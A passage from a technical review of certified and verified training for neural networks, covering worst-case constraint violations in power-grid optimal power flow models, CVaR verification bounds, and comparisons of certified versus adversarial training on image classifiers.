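| 57 buses, DC | 1,708 | 1,230 | 361 |
| 118 buses, DC | 2,374 | 2,334 | 1,801 |
| 162 buses, DC | 12,202 | 11,418 | 6,985 |
| 39 buses, AC | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 57 buses, AC | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| 118 buses, AC | 8,679 | 9,069 | 4,659 |
| 162 buses, AC | 13,342 | 13,141 | 10,305 |

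The worst-case loss reduced the largest violation by 23% to 100% compared with ordinary training, and the average error on test patterns stayed the same or fell slightly. The penalty at the data points reduced the largest violation much less on the larger grids. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found that such penalties cut the largest generator violation by at least 25%, so their effect seems to depend on the details of training.

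A smaller violation can still be unsafe. On the 162-bus grid, the remaining violation of 10,305 MW exceeds the grid's maximum total demand of 7,239 MW. Only the 39-bus AC network provably kept every generator within its limits.

Training took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for an ordinary network, even though these networks had only 45 ReLUs. A faster version adjusts a network after ordinary training and penalizes changes to the weights that matter for its accuracy. This added 10 to 15 minutes and reduced the largest violation by 20% to 30% on the two biggest AC grids. Continuing beyond 25 steps gave little benefit on one grid and made the violation grow again on the other.

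### Linear bounds on grids of up to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues replaced the exact search with CROWN's linear bounds, which are fast enough to recalculate throughout training. They used grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid they generated 55,000 demand patterns, in which every demand was between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and demands tended to rise and fall together. They used 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

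They compared two designs. A power network predicts the power and voltage of each generator, and a conventional solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the generator outputs and line currents. The solver ensures that supply matches demand, but bounds can't be propagated through it. Training could therefore penalize the ceiling on violations of every limit for the voltage networks, but only those of the generator power and voltage limits for the power networks.

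All the networks were trained with penalties for violations at the data points, and half also had a penalty on ceilings over the whole input domain. For each type of limit, this second penalty was the mean of the ceilings for all the generators, buses or lines that the limit applies to.

The power in a voltage network's predictions is a product of voltages and currents, and linear bounds on products are loose when the factors have wide ranges. If two factors each lie between −1 and 1, the standard bounds allow their product to be anywhere from −1 to 1 even at the point where both factors are zero. Halving both ranges narrows this to between −0.25 and 0.25. Giraud and colleagues therefore trained the voltage networks in stages:

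1. For the first 50 passes over the data, use only the ordinary loss.
2. Then add the ceilings on voltages and currents, which narrows their ranges.
3. After 300 passes, add the ceilings on generator power, and update the bounds on the products every 50 passes.
4. After 500 passes, set half of the weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further, and continue to 1,000 passes.

After training, they calculated the final ceilings with a stronger method that includes branch and bound. It tests whether the violation can exceed a given level. If it proves that this is impossible, it tries a lower level. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, it tries a higher one. They limited the whole search to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the others.

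The table shows the largest violation of a generator power limit, in per-unit values. One unit is usually 100 MW in such test grids. Each cell gives the result first without the penalty on ceilings, then with it.

| Network | Largest in 5,000 test patterns | Verified ceiling over the whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 / 0.00 | 2.37 / 1.31 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 / 0.00 | 6.06 / 1.14 |
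| 300 buses, power | 0.00 / 0.00 | 29.73 / 16.50 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 / 0.00 | 38.86 / 4.11 |
| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 |

Every upper bound on the maximum was lower with the penalty, in the most extreme case 4.66 instead of 3,820. But the searches that produced these bounds had a time limit, so the bounds don't show how much the true maximum changed. For the 793-bus voltage network, the true maximum was between 0.75 and 3,820 without the penalty and between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. These ranges overlap, so the true maximum could have risen.

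Some of the gap certainly comes from loose ceilings. When Giraud and colleagues shrank the input domain, the ceilings for the power networks fell almost to zero, but those for the voltage networks stayed high even on tiny domains. Some of the improvement is probably real too, since Venzke and colleagues found violations far above the sampled ones in ordinary grid networks. The penalty clearly improved how much an operator can prove. A ceiling of 3,820 units, about 29 times the grid's nominal load, is useless, but one of 4.66 might help an operator choose a safety margin.

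A ceiling of zero proves that no demand pattern in the domain breaks the limit. With the penalty, the 57-bus voltage network had a ceiling of zero for all line flows, compared with 10.96 without the penalty. The 118-bus power network had a ceiling of zero, to two decimal places, for generator voltages.

Some sampled violations rose, as in the first two voltage rows of the table. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in the test set rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for the voltage network. For the 793-bus voltage network, the average match between predicted and actual demand at a bus fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. An operator who cares about typical days as well as the worst one therefore has to check the network's performance on both.

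The penalty is also a mean, so it can be low while a few ceilings stay high. On the 118-bus voltage network, it brought the ceilings for more than 70% of the generator limits below 0.5% of capacity but left one generator's ceiling at 10.8%. Replacing the mean with a CVaR over the ceilings would concentrate the penalty on the highest ones.

The extra training time was modest. With the penalty, training took 0.9 to 1.01 times as long as without it for the power networks and 1.12 to 1.42 times as long for the voltage networks. The slowest training run, on the 793-bus grid, took 28 hours instead of 20.

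### A ceiling on CVaR

Verification can also put a ceiling on CVaR itself. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Kishida (2025) assumes that the developer knows only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the inputs, and considers the highest CVaR under any distribution that has them:

$$\sup_{P\,:\,\text{mean }\mu,\;\text{covariance }\Sigma}\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[L(x)\big].$$

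For a quadratic loss L, semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, gives this value exactly. A network with ReLUs is not quadratic, but each ReLU satisfies quadratic conditions such as h(h − z) = 0, where z is its input and h is its output. Combining these conditions gives an upper bound on the CVaR of the network's output.

The upper bound on CVaR is high because so little is known about the distribution. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the CVaR of their squared distance from the origin at α = 0.1 is 6.6 under a normal distribution, but can be as high as 20 under other distributions.

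Kishida also tested a digit classifier with 32 hidden ReLUs on random inputs from six distributions, all with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The margin is the score for 6 minus the highest other score. The average margin over the worst 20% of inputs was 4.28 for the normal distribution and −0.09 for the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. A bound that holds for every distribution with this mean and covariance must cover the Student's t result.

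The method checks a trained network rather than training one. A developer also usually has to estimate the mean and covariance from data, and a rare case missing from the dataset can make both estimates wrong.

### When certified training beats adversarial training

Training on verified losses, known as certified training, usually makes image classifiers easier to verify but less accurate on unchanged images. Adversarial training gives better accuracy against known attacks but produces networks that are hard to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer is provably right throughout the region.

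One might expect tighter bounds to make training better, but plain intervals have worked best. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report one explanation from earlier research: tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. The leading methods now mix the two sides of the inequality above. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

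$$a\,\ell_{\text{verified}}+(1-a)\,\ell_{\text{search}},$$

where a sets the balance. Another, SABR, calculates interval bounds only for a small box around the worst input that a search has found. Neither loss is always a ceiling, so the proof has to come from verification after training. Melis and colleagues replace the search term with one that teaches the network to imitate an adversarially trained network. In their tests, matching that network's outputs gave a certified accuracy up to 5.4 points higher than matching its internal features.

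*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares four certified training methods over a range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, SABR and MTL-IBP did best. At 8/255, all the methods performed about equally well, including the original interval method from 2019. The paper also reports that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set, and that tuning on separate validation data gave worse results in every case.

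Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, argue that whether interval or adversarial training works better depends on the dataset. On handwritten digits, they verified up to 78% of images for a network trained with intervals and 65% for an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.006, they verified 1% for the interval-trained network and 67% for the adversarially trained one.

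This comparison is weak evidence. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was trained on changes four times as large as those used for the other network. On the digits, the share of images verified for the interval-trained network rose from 18% to 78% as the allowed change grew from 0.01 to 0.08. The share can't rise for a fixed network and fixed images, because the larger region contains the smaller one, and a different random sample of 512 images wouldn't explain a 60-point difference. Kaulen and colleagues kept only CIFAR-10 settings with at least 40% certified accuracy for changes of 2/255 (about 0.008), and some of their interval-trained networks met this condition, but the interval-trained network in *Veriphi* scored 0% at that size.

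Certified training is the better choice when a developer needs a proof, the changes to the input are small and some loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable. If resistance to known attacks is enough, adversarial training is usually more accurate.

### What the ceilings assume

Each certified upper bound applies only to a specified region of input space. In image classification, this is usually a small region around each labelled photograph. If the dataset contains no images of watermelons, these regions probably don't either, so certified training still depends on which inputs the dataset covers. The grid studies avoid this problem because each demand has a known range, and the product of these ranges is the whole input domain. However, the bound does not cover a demand of 105%, which is outside that domain, and the proof no longer applies to the grid if a line fails.

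A computer must also be able to check the property without a labelled answer for every input. A generator limit is a number, so a verifier can compare it with the network's output at any demand pattern. Nobody has a formula for whether a picture shows a face, so for images a verifier can prove only that the network's answer stays the same near a labelled photograph. This is useful only if the correct answer stays the same there too.

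Finally, the network has to be small enough to bound. Giraud and colleagues' largest network had 750 hidden units, and the exact method of Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis was slow with only 45. The difficulty also depends on the size of the region. Deshmukh and colleagues ran their verifier on a network with 106 million weights that plans cargo flights, allowing changes of up to 5% around each of ten sampled problems. The verifier took an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. It verified the property for four problems and found an allowed change that broke it for the other six.
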